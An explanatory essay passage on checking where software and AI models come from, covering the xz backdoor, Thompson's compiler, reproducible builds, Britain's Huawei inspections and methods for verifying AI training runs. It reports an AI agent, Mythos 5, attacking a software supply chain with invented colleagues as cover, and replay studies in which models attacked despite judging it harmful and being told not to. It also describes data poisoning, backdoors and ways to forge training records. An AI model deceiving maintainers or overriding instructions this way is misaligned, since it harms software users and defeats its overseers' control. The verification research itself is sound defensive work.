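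SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. He was browsing projects to improve his programming portfolio after more than 20 rejected internship applications (CybersecAsia, 2026). So an outsider who happened to be looking caught this attack too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

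Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task, and nothing suggests that it served a hidden principal. But in a day and a half it used some of Jia Tan's methods, doing useful work as cover and inventing people to support it. It did not try to build trust over years, which may be why it failed. Przymus and Durieux had warned in 2025 that language models could make believable contributions easy to produce. A volunteer maintainer might then face many patient impostors at once.

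AISI researchers later replayed the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm somebody. When left to continue its task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven tested models frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would cause harm. This gives auditors another reason not to rely on a model's answers about itself.

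### What has changed since 2024

Collin reviewed almost three years of Jia Tan's changes and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. A long-standing contributor became xz's second maintainer, and in January 2025 Collin opened an account for donations. Przymus and Durieux report more interest in funding important projects and sharing control of them, but a donations page is a modest remedy when essential software depends on one tired volunteer.

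Distributions changed some of their practices faster. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day of Freund's private warning, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Building from the repository would have left out the trigger code. An attacker could respond by putting all the malicious code in the repository, but readers would then have a chance of seeing it. By April 2025, systemd was reducing the number of outside libraries it loaded, OpenSSH's developers were looking for ways to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary, and programmers had written new tools for checking packages. Przymus and Durieux also note a growing emphasis on reproducible builds, although rebuilding from Jia Tan's own package would have reproduced the backdoor.

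Signatures remain a weak point. Cloudsmith (2026), which sells software supply-chain tools, relays a report that attackers have taken over maintainers' accounts and published malware with valid signatures and provenance records. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* suggests requiring two of three parties, such as the maintainer, a distribution and an outside auditor, to approve each release. Under that rule, Jia Tan would have needed a second key or a second person's consent.

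In an AI consortium, the approvers could come from different countries and know one another's identities, which would rule out invented colleagues like Kumar and Ens. They would still have to spot the flaws in the code. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan disabled a security feature in xz with a tiny typo, and the records list Collin as the committer. He probably looked at the change and missed the typo.

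## Reproducible builds and Huawei's code: matching a program to its source

Collin could have spotted Jia Tan's typo because it was in the source code. Forty years earlier, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code. A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the computer runs and people can hardly read. A compromised compiler can add instructions that aren't in the source.

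### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he built such a compiler in two stages. He first made a compiler that recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a backdoor while translating it. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the trick. A compiler must itself be compiled, so Thompson made his version recognise its own source too, and put both tricks into any new compiler it produced. He could then delete both from the compiler's source. After that, anyone who compiled the clean source with the existing binary got another compiler containing both tricks.

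Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling, ACSAC 2005*, traces the idea to work that Karger and Schell published in 1974, before the lecture. Thompson made it famous and also tried it on a real system, whose owners never noticed. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* adds that they missed it even when they disassembled the binaries (turned the machine instructions back into a readable form), because the compromised compiler had also altered the disassembler.

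Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could use other tools in the same way, down to the microcode inside a processor, where the trick would be even harder to detect. Taken literally, this rules out trusting almost any computer, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler, let alone makes their own chips.

### Wheeler's second compiler

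David Wheeler found a way to check a suspect compiler without trusting it, which he called diverse double-compiling. It needs the compiler's source code (*s*), the suspect binary (*A*) and a second compiler from somebody else (*T*).

1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, is a compiler that behaves as *s* prescribes, although its bytes differ from those of *A* because *T* translates in its own way.
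2. Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁, to get *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, byte by byte.

If *A* has not been tampered with, it was produced by compiling *s* with a compiler that behaves as *s* specifies. The auditor made *A*₂ the same way, so the two files should be identical. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, *A*₂ will lack it and the files will differ.

The method works even if *T* is slow, badly written or contains a backdoor, provided that *T* does not recognise *s* and alter the result to match *A*. An attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, without knowing which second compiler an auditor might choose. Two countries that distrust each other could each supply their own. They would need to check the history of both compilers, though, because if somebody originally built *T* using *A*, *T* may have inherited any backdoor in *A*.

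The comparison also works only if a compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, supported the method with a formal proof and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. A match proves that the binary corresponds to the source, so if the source contains a backdoor, the binary will contain it too and the files will still match.

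### How a reproducible build works

Reproducible builds apply the same sort of comparison to software in general. Two people who compile the same source on their own computers usually get different files even when both are honest, so developers have to eliminate the harmless differences before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering.

The developers first fix the exact source code and the exact versions of the compiler and every library. Debian records these in a small file for each package, using a format its developers designed in 2014 (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Next, the developers remove whatever varies from one computer to another. Many programs store the time they were compiled, so developers substitute a fixed date, such as that of the last change to the source. Other common sources of variation are the order in which a computer lists its files, the name of the folder,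 the language settings and random numbers. Independent parties then compile the source under the recorded conditions and publish the fingerprints of their files.

Suppose that five parties rebuild a package whose official fingerprint begins with 7c1e:

| Rebuilder | Fingerprint begins |
|---|---|
| A university | 7c1e |
| A software company | 7c1e |
| A government agency in one country | 7c1e |
| A government agency in another | 7c1e |
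| A volunteer | 93ab |

The volunteer may have installed the wrong version of a library, or an intruder may have got into the volunteer's computer. But the volunteer could also be the only one with a clean compiler, so the rebuilders should compare the two files and find what differs rather than take a vote. A stray date is a small bug for the developers to fix, but a function that appears only in the official file, and that nothing in the source accounts for, is a serious problem.

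If all five rebuilders had produced the same file and it had differed from the official one, suspicion would have fallen on the official build server. Reproducible builds are best at exposing attacks on that server. In 2020, for example, intruders at the American company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into an update while the company's server was compiling it, and left the stored source code clean.

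Users can't investigate every mismatch, so they need a rule for when to install a program. Debian (2026) lists an add-on for its installer, called repro-threshold, that works with thresholds. With five rebuilders, a user might require three to confirm the official file. If an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each rebuilder, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least three is

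10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Requiring all five rebuilders to agree would be even safer against a false confirmation, but then any one of them could block an update. If each had a 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail about 23% of the time. Independence matters more than the exact threshold, because five rebuilders who rent computers from the same company give much less protection than five independent ones.

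### How far Debian has got

In 2025 van Baal-Ilić announced that more than 95% of Debian's coming release was reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Running statistics from Reproducible Builds, a project that works with many distributions, show that 36,285 of 37,679 packages (96.3%) in the following release, Debian 14, are reproducible in test builds. Another 2.0% compile but produce different output, and 1.3% do not compile. A separate service, which Reproducible Builds (2026) described in its February report, tries to rebuild the official packages that people install.

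Debian made this aim a rule on 9 May 2026, when Gevers (2026) announced for its release team that the software that admits packages to the next release would block new packages that could not be reproduced and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible. He expected some exceptions but hoped there would be fewer over time. The 2.0% is still 761 packages, and an attacker needs only one that many people install.

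Thompson's problem remains. Debian's rebuilders normally use the compiler binaries that Debian supplies, so a backdoor hidden in one of them would appear in every rebuild and the fingerprints would still match. Some developers therefore try to build everything from a base small enough for a person to check. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another free software distribution, reported that they could start from a program of 357 bytes. It builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and the chain eventually reaches GCC and the rest of the distribution. The process still runs on an existing operating system and a processor that somebody else made, and it relies on some existing binaries to manage the work.

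### Whether rebuilding would have caught xz

Debian's ordinary rebuild check would have passed the xz backdoor, because every rebuilder who started from Jia Tan's release package would have produced the same backdoored library. Freund noted in his warning that the hidden instructions ran only during a package build for Debian or a distribution like Red Hat's. A programmer who compiled xz outside a package build would have got a clean library, but rebuilders copy the official conditions to avoid such differences.

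Comparing the release package with the public repository could have exposed the attack. An auditor could have used standard tools to generate the usual extra release files from the repository, then set aside every file in the package that matched. That would have left a build script that was absent from the repository and differed from the standard version used elsewhere. Someone would still have had to ask Jia Tan about the script and doubt the answer.

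So the check has to cover every step from the repository, where people review changes, to the installed binary. Even then, the disguised test files would have passed unless the project refused any file that nobody can regenerate from readable source.

### Britain's inspectors inside Huawei

Anyone can rebuild Debian's packages because the source is public. Britain tried to match binaries to source for Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that kept its code secret. Huawei had been supplying British networks since the mid-2000s. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the products it sold in Britain.

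Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the inspectors answered in practice to the British state. All permanent staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that three recruits failed vetting in 2017 after they had started work and had to leave. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products mattered to national security.

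The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014. The NCSC's chief executive chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. It worked by consensus, but if the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and found no major problem. The accountants' complaints were mostly about paperwork and late deliveries. In 2020, for instance, six of the centre's nine requests for hardware arrived after the agreed deadline, though the Board thought the delays had done no harm.

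Unlike Britain with Huawei, most of Crypto AG's customers had no permanent team of experts who were loyal to the buyer and could read the supplier's source code. Huawei also took a risk, because the inspectors reported weaknesses to the NCSC, whose parent agency spies on foreign networks. The inspectors normally told Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 they held back the details of one nationally significant flaw so that British operators could protect themselves first.

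### Why the code would not match

Reading Huawei's source code was of limited use unless the software running in British networks was built from it. HCSEC first tried to confirm this match in 2011. The table draws on the history in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) and on the Board's other reports.

| Date | Progress in matching source to binary |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails, because staff at Huawei's headquarters have been sending only part of the code |
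| December 2016 | Huawei promises the full code and the environments for building it |
| December 2017 | Huawei has delivered all the code again, and every new package is larger than before |
| 2018 | HCSEC can match one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator can deploy that version |
| 2019 | HCSEC has matched eight product builds |
| 2020 | Huawei supplies eight builds that meet the standard, and has promised the same for all official releases to British operators from December |

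For most of its first seven years, the centre was examining code that could not have produced the software on the equipment in use. The HCSEC Oversight Board's explanation was that the staff who prepared the deliveries extracted only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Somebody hiding a backdoor could still have left it in the code that stayed in China. The Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, although the Board already knew about the incomplete code and the builds that nobody could repeat. A year later, the Board lowered its assessment to "only limited assurance".

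Having all the code was not enough to match it to Huawei's products, because Huawei had little control over its build process. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build machines cluttered with old source code and the remains of earlier builds. Some of the compilers were out of date and gave different results from the same input. Components with the same version number had different contents. HCSEC could not recreate many of these build environments, so it could not hold the inputs constant, which is the first step of a reproducible build.

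Britain's Board wanted only "binary equivalence", which allowed HCSEC's binary to differ from Huawei's if the differences were easy to explain, such as a timestamp. Under this standard somebody has to judge each difference, which is harder than comparing two hashes.

The variety of products made the problem worse. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each separately. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so British inspectors could not rely on the findings of inspectors in other countries. By then Huawei could match particular products to their source code when Britain asked, but it did so as a special project rather than as a normal result of how it made software, and the NCSC doubted that this would last.

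An open project would have exposed Huawei's build problems sooner, because any outsider who tried to compile the code would have failed. But Huawei could have made its builds reproducible while keeping the code private. HCSEC could then have confirmed for Britain that the products matched the source code, and other governments would have had to decide whether to believe HCSEC.

### Bad engineering or a planted backdoor

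HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. Many were serious, and most were of familiar kinds, such as default passwords and badly handled memory. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of a common encryption library, along with 304 partial copies. Huawei had reduced these to six full and 17 partial copies in a later version of the software, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

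One finding did involve concealment. Huawei required its programmers to copy data with functions that check whether the data will fit. In places the code used a function with a safe-sounding name, but a line elsewhere redefined that name to mean the unsafe version. The Board wrote that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". If so, they were most likely deceiving their own managers, who wanted to see the safe functions in use.

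In both 2019 and 2020 the Board reported that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Ciaran Martin, then the NCSC's head, said in ITPro's *UK yet to decide security policy for 5G rollout* that he would be obliged to report any evidence of malevolence by Huawei and had not yet had to.

The Board did not conclude that Huawei's technology was free of backdoors, although a statement from Huawei (2019) presented the Board's report as confirmation that they "do not exist". The Board's inspectors could not be sure that the code they had read was the code in the deployed equipment, so they could not rule out backdoors in that equipment. The Board also warned that even a perfect match between source and binary would not show that the source was secure.

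The poor quality of the code would have made a backdoor hard to recognise. If one of 300 reported flaws had been deliberate, HCSEC would have described it along with the others, Huawei would have fixed it, and people might never have learned that it was planted. Inspection still helps in that case, because the flaw gets fixed either way. But an attacker might not need to plant a flaw, and could exploit an accidental one instead. A report from the defence think tank RUSI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Boss*, argued that hiding a backdoor is far easier than finding one and that the Chinese side had the advantage in resources.

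It is less clear whether Huawei's engineering was unusually bad. The programmer John Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, thought the security problems the inspectors found were typical of the whole industry. HCSEC examined only Huawei, so its reports don't compare the company with other suppliers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Fortune (2019), accepted that other suppliers might have similar faults but thought this was irrelevant, because they weren't trying to "make a not-fully-trusted partner into a trusted one," as Britain and Huawei were.

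### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government still thought it could manage the risk. It barred Huawei from the core of the 5G network and limited it to 35% of the outer part, which connects phones and other devices to the masts. Six months later it decided to remove the company from 5G altogether. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020, and they had until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment they already had.

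The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributes the decision to American sanctions of May 2020, which cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. The decision did not result from the discovery of a backdoor. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for the new designs' security. The NCSC had already found that products Huawei had modified after earlier sanctions would need much more hardware inspection, which might limit how many products HCSEC could check. Ten years of inspection had taught the British a lot about particular versions of particular products, but much of that knowledge would not apply to new ones.

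The sanctions may not have been the only reason for the ban, since Washington had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei for some time. When the UK government put the ban into law in October 2022, it sent legal directions to 35 operators and a separate notice to Huawei explaining why it considered the company a risk. The government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) describes the sanctions as one of the reasons in that notice. The directions also required operators to remove Huawei from the core of their networks by the end of 2023.

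The sanctions also affected HCSEC, which had trouble buying equipment and tools because it was part of Huawei's British company. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company, which Huawei still indirectly owned. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) counts 39 staff and predicts that the centre will remain essential while Huawei's equipment stays in British networks. It also criticises a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Such a limit makes it easier to steer inspectors away from a problem.

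In April 2026 the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, answered a request for a list of operators' breaches of the ban. Its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), states that Ofcom holds no such list. Ofcom collects information on the operators' progress and reports it to the Secretary of State, who decides whether they have complied.

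## Repeating an AI training run: can anyone check where a model came from?

Huawei's British inspectors were trying to match a program to its source code. To do the same for an AI model, an auditor would have to retrain it from the declared data and code and check whether the same weights came out. If they did, the auditor would know that the developer had not trained on anything undisclosed or altered the weights afterwards. Hardly any model can pass this test yet, even when its developer has published the data and code.

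### What open projects have published

The closest precedent for open multinational AI is the language model BLOOM. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that hundreds of researchers in the BigScience collaboration trained the model for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government paid for. The researchers came from many countries, but the training took place in France, so everyone elsewhere had to trust that it followed the published recipe.

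Later projects have published more. Apertus comes from a consortium within one country, made up of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The American institute Ai2 went further with the latest version of OLMo. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released what they call the entire "model flow", from the raw data to the finished model.

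| Model | Largest version | What the developers published besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion parameters | Training data and code |
| Apertus | 70 billion parameters | Code, intermediate checkpoints, tests, and scripts for reconstructing the training data |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion parameters | Training data, code, intermediate checkpoints from every stage, and training logs |

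Crypto AG's customers had little reason to trust it besides Swiss neutrality, whereas anyone who doubts Apertus can examine how its developers made it. But the models that are easiest to examine are not the most capable. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, as Ibrahim reported in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (2026), but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

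These records can help an auditor even if nobody repeats the training. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first version, which came with more than 500 checkpoints and a tool for looking up which data the model had seen at each step. Suppose auditors discover that a finished model writes insecure code for one government's users. They can test the checkpoint from halfway through the run, then one from a quarter or three quarters of the way through, and keep halving the interval. With 500 checkpoints, about nine tests will show which two checkpoints the behaviour first appeared between, and the auditors can then concentrate on the data from that interval. This works only if the model keeps the behaviour after learning it and the auditors already know what to test for.

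The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website describes the project's data, code, weights and methods as "all documented and reproducible". An outsider with enough chips could train a very similar model. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that even someone who followed the published recipe exactly would get slightly different weights, and they say the same of three other fully open models, OLMo, Marin and Pythia. Nobody seems to have published a bit-for-bit rebuild of any of these models.

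### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation in a training run, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose that a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, both small numbers disappear:

100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100

100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100

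If it adds the small numbers first, they survive:

0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8

100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101

Real chips keep more digits, but they add very long lists of numbers, and the rounding errors from each training step carry over into the next.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their results in an order that depends on its design. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software and random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. The weights drifted further apart as training went on. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes. A chip that multiplies two numbers and adds a third may round once or twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's normally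 keep them. Each manufacturer has its own random-number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on different manufacturers' chips.

Programmers can make a training run repeatable on one machine, but that is a weaker property than being repeatable across machines. The popular training software PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. An auditor in another country may have a different release and a different platform.

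Most developers can tolerate small differences in weights between training runs, because the resulting models get similar test scores. The differences are a serious problem for an auditor, because the fingerprints won't match. The auditor has to accept weights that are only close to the declared ones, and somebody could hide a small alteration within that tolerance.

### Exact repetition and its cost

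Engineers have found it easier to repeat a finished model's outputs exactly than to repeat its training exactly. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model's answers varied mainly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the order in which numbers are added. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company's fix gave identical answers 1,000 times in a row but reduced the model's output per second by about 61.5%. Another team later cut that reduction to about 34%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that outputs were identical without such a fix if the chip model, the software, the number format and the way of splitting the model across chips all stayed the same, except for some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference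 Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the layers that multiply by the weights.

This could help a government check which model a company serves to customers. An inspector with a copy of the approved weights could re-run a sample of logged requests on the same kind of chip. Any difference from the logged outputs would suggest the company was using other weights or settings.

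Training is harder, but a leading developer has already done much of the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that makes the Chinese company's training and inference deterministic from end to end, with a reported "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted this for debugging and for consistent behaviour between stages. Outsiders can't use it to trace the weights to their origin, because DeepSeek doesn't publish all its training data. But an inspector allowed onto DeepSeek's premises would have a much better starting point than HCSEC had at Huawei.

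In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a small language model, with everything needed for anyone to repeat any step of its pre-training exactly. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add numbers in the same order, round them by the same rule and draw random numbers from the same sequence. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. An auditor can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same bits. Engineering problems interrupted the original run several times, so the team had to repeat some steps and used them to check that the fingerprints matched.

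The run took about 28 days on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed roughly five times as much computing as it would have with standard software. Gensyn therefore used only a tenth of the data that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Replaying all 80,957 steps on one H100 at the original pace would take

48 × 27.8 days ≈ 1,334 days,

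or more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If the volunteers picked steps at random and made 80,957 checks in all, about 37% of the steps would still go unchecked, so somebody would have to assign the steps. Invented volunteers like the ones who vouched for Jia Tan could also report checks they had never made.

A subtler weakness is that RepOps, the library the system depends on, is proprietary. An auditor who replays a step with RepOps uses the same software that trained the model, so a trick hidden in the library would affect both runs and the fingerprints would still match. This is Thompson's compiler problem again, and Wheeler's answer would help here too. Someone else could write a second library that follows the same arithmetical rules, and auditors could compare the results.

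### Re-running part of the training

An auditor who can't afford to repeat the whole run can repeat part of it. In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer hands over its saved checkpoints, its settings and the training data in the order it was used. The auditor picks two checkpoints, trains from the first and measures how far the resulting weights are from those in the second. If the weights moved 100 units between the developer's checkpoints and the auditor's copy ends up 2 units from the developer's, the error is about 2%. The auditor decides in advance how large an error to attribute to rounding.

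Suppose that a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs 50 of them. The auditor picks these at random, after the developer has handed over fingerprints of all the checkpoints, so the developer can't tidy up the chosen segments. If the developer secretly altered one segment, the chance of choosing it is

50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

If the developer altered ten, the chance of choosing at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

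The auditor would have to re-run about 260 segments to be 95% sure of checking at least one of the ten altered segments. If only one segment had been altered, the auditor would have to re-run 950, nearly the whole run, to be equally sure of checking it.

An attacker might need to tamper with only one training step to plant a backdoor. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 287,000 tokens, while a typical step of Open-1B's training used 4.7 million. All the poison would fit into about 6% of one of the run's 80,957 steps. A model may forget what it learned in one early step, so an attacker would probably choose a late step or spread the poison across several. Auditors could respond by checking the end of the run more thoroughly.

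A more basic flaw in proof of learning is that a dishonest developer can forge the checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues cite several teams that fooled the method, partly by exploiting the allowance for rounding errors. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two of the tricks. The forger can claim that the starting weights were random when they were close to the final ones, or can design fake data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

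### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Choi and colleagues block both tricks by not letting the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset, combined with a random number, and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing one bit of one document then gives completely different starting weights and a completely different order, so a forger designing a document to push the weights in some direction can't know what the weights will be when training reaches it.

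They also found a cheap way to test whether a model really trained on the declared data. A model's loss on a document measures how badly it predicts the text. For a document *d*, they calculate

memorisation of *d* = average loss on unseen documents − loss on *d*

If the model's loss averages 3.0 on unseen documents and is 2.6 on document *d*, its memorisation of *d* is 0.4. This figure jumps just after the model trains on *d*, then fades slowly. If the records are honest, the jump appears at the checkpoint predicted by the recorded data order. The auditor needs only to run the model on a sample of documents, which takes far less computation than training.

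In experiments on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the test exposed invented checkpoints and records stitched together from two different runs. It also detected when the developer had secretly left some of the declared data out of training. The pattern was clearer in larger models, although it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

Secret additions are much harder to find, because an auditor can't test whether the model has memorized undeclared documents. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to the data for one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running that segment confirmed the problem. But they acknowledge that the method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, so nobody knows the data in advance. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning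 in post-training, including for Olmo 3.

The low-compute test is good at showing that a model learned from the declared data, but poor at ruling out other training data.

### Auditors with different chips

Srivastava and colleagues close this gap by having an auditor repeat the whole run and check for an exact match. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds after each operation, so two kinds of chip usually get the same number. Occasionally a result falls almost exactly between two values, and one chip would round up while the other rounded down. The developer records which way it rounded in these doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those choices. In their experiments, the auditor had to make at most about 25 such corrections per step.

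If the final fingerprints differ, the two sides can find where their runs diverged without comparing every checkpoint. They first compare the midpoint checkpoint. If it matches, the runs diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. They then repeat the process on that half. For 1,000 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to isolate the disputed segment. A judge with modest equipment can then re-run just that segment and decide which side is wrong, so this also exposes a false accusation by an auditor.

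This method suits a consortium in which one country hosts the training. Each of the other members could appoint its own auditor with its own chips, and one honest and competent auditor could expose undeclared training data. The host could still manipulate the record of rounding choices, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let it choose among nearly identical models, not insert a backdoor of its own design. They say that argument needs more work, and they had not yet adapted the method to training spread over many chips. Open-1B achieves the same exactness on 48 chips by fixing the order of addition, which requires no record of roundings.

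### Proofs for developers who keep their models secret

All these checks require somebody outside the company to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that by letting a developer convince an auditor that a calculation on secret numbers was correct without revealing them. In principle, a developer could publish fingerprints of its data and its model and prove that training on that data had produced that model.

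Such proofs are hard to produce because they require so much computing. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented an early system for networks with millions of parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 15 to 22 minutes, depending on the account, to prove one training step of an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. At 15 minutes a step, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years, even though the classifier is 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

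Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so they prove its score on a test, which is easier. The developer first commits to the model's weights, in effect by publishing a fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what the committed weights score on them. The developer therefore can't train on the questions beforehand or swap in a better-behaved model for the test. Despite the paper's title, this proves nothing about how the model was trained. It is a black-box audit with stronger guarantees, and like other black-box audits it can miss narrow loyalties.

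Researchers have tried all these methods on models much smaller than those at the frontier:

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus any segments the auditor re-runs |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual training time for the developer, and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
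| Fixed order of addition (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | About five times the usual computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations at the largest size |

Secure chips are another way to keep the data private. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, along with a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with the key. In principle, a project could have the chips sign fingerprints of the training code, the data and the resulting weights, and a foreign government could check the signatures without seeing any of the three. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode of this kind.

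Srivastava and colleagues mention two drawbacks. Training in the protected mode is slower, and an attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee for everyone. The second is a particular problem for a multinational project, because the country that hosts the computers physically holds thousands of chips and needs to extract the key from only one. The other members must also trust the manufacturer, which designed the chip and installed the key. If they distrust the manufacturer's government, they face the same risk as Crypto AG's customers did.

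### What an exact match leaves open

As with software, a perfect match shows which data and code produced the weights, but not whether that data and code were clean. Knowing which documents went into a model is also not enough to know what it learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their audit lets people be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

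Gensyn's own dataset contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the filters that the collections' creators had already applied. If somebody had slipped poisoned pages into one of the collections, every volunteer who replayed the training would still get the correct fingerprint. Hernández-Cano and colleagues deliberately included such material in Apertus's additional pre-training data, in the form of synthetic documents made for research on poisoning and memorisation. They disclosed and labelled these documents, so they are not a backdoor, but an unlabelled set would pass a replay just as easily.

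Replaying a run also doesn't show why the developer chose that run. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of Olmo 3's post-training several times with different settings. This is normal practice, but a dishonest developer could train many candidates by the declared method and keep one that happened to favour its interests. Designers of encryption standards have a similar opportunity when they choose among several reasonable-looking constants. A consortium can reduce this opportunity by fixing the selection rule and the seed in advance. Gensyn used the seed 42, a number programmers often pick, so there is little reason to suspect that it was chosen for its effect on the model. If the members generated the seed jointly, an exact replay would prove that the host had used it and rule out the kind of tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

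An exact match is most useful against someone who acts after the members have agreed on the data, such as a host government that adds documents during training or an intruder who swaps the weights. With a match, the people searching the data for poison also know they have the right dataset. Lamerton and Roger knew this from the start because they had built the dataset themselves.

### Who could check a frontier model

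Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100s. A well-funded university consortium might just be able to afford to repeat that. With Open-1B's fivefold overhead, it would cost nearly $14 million.

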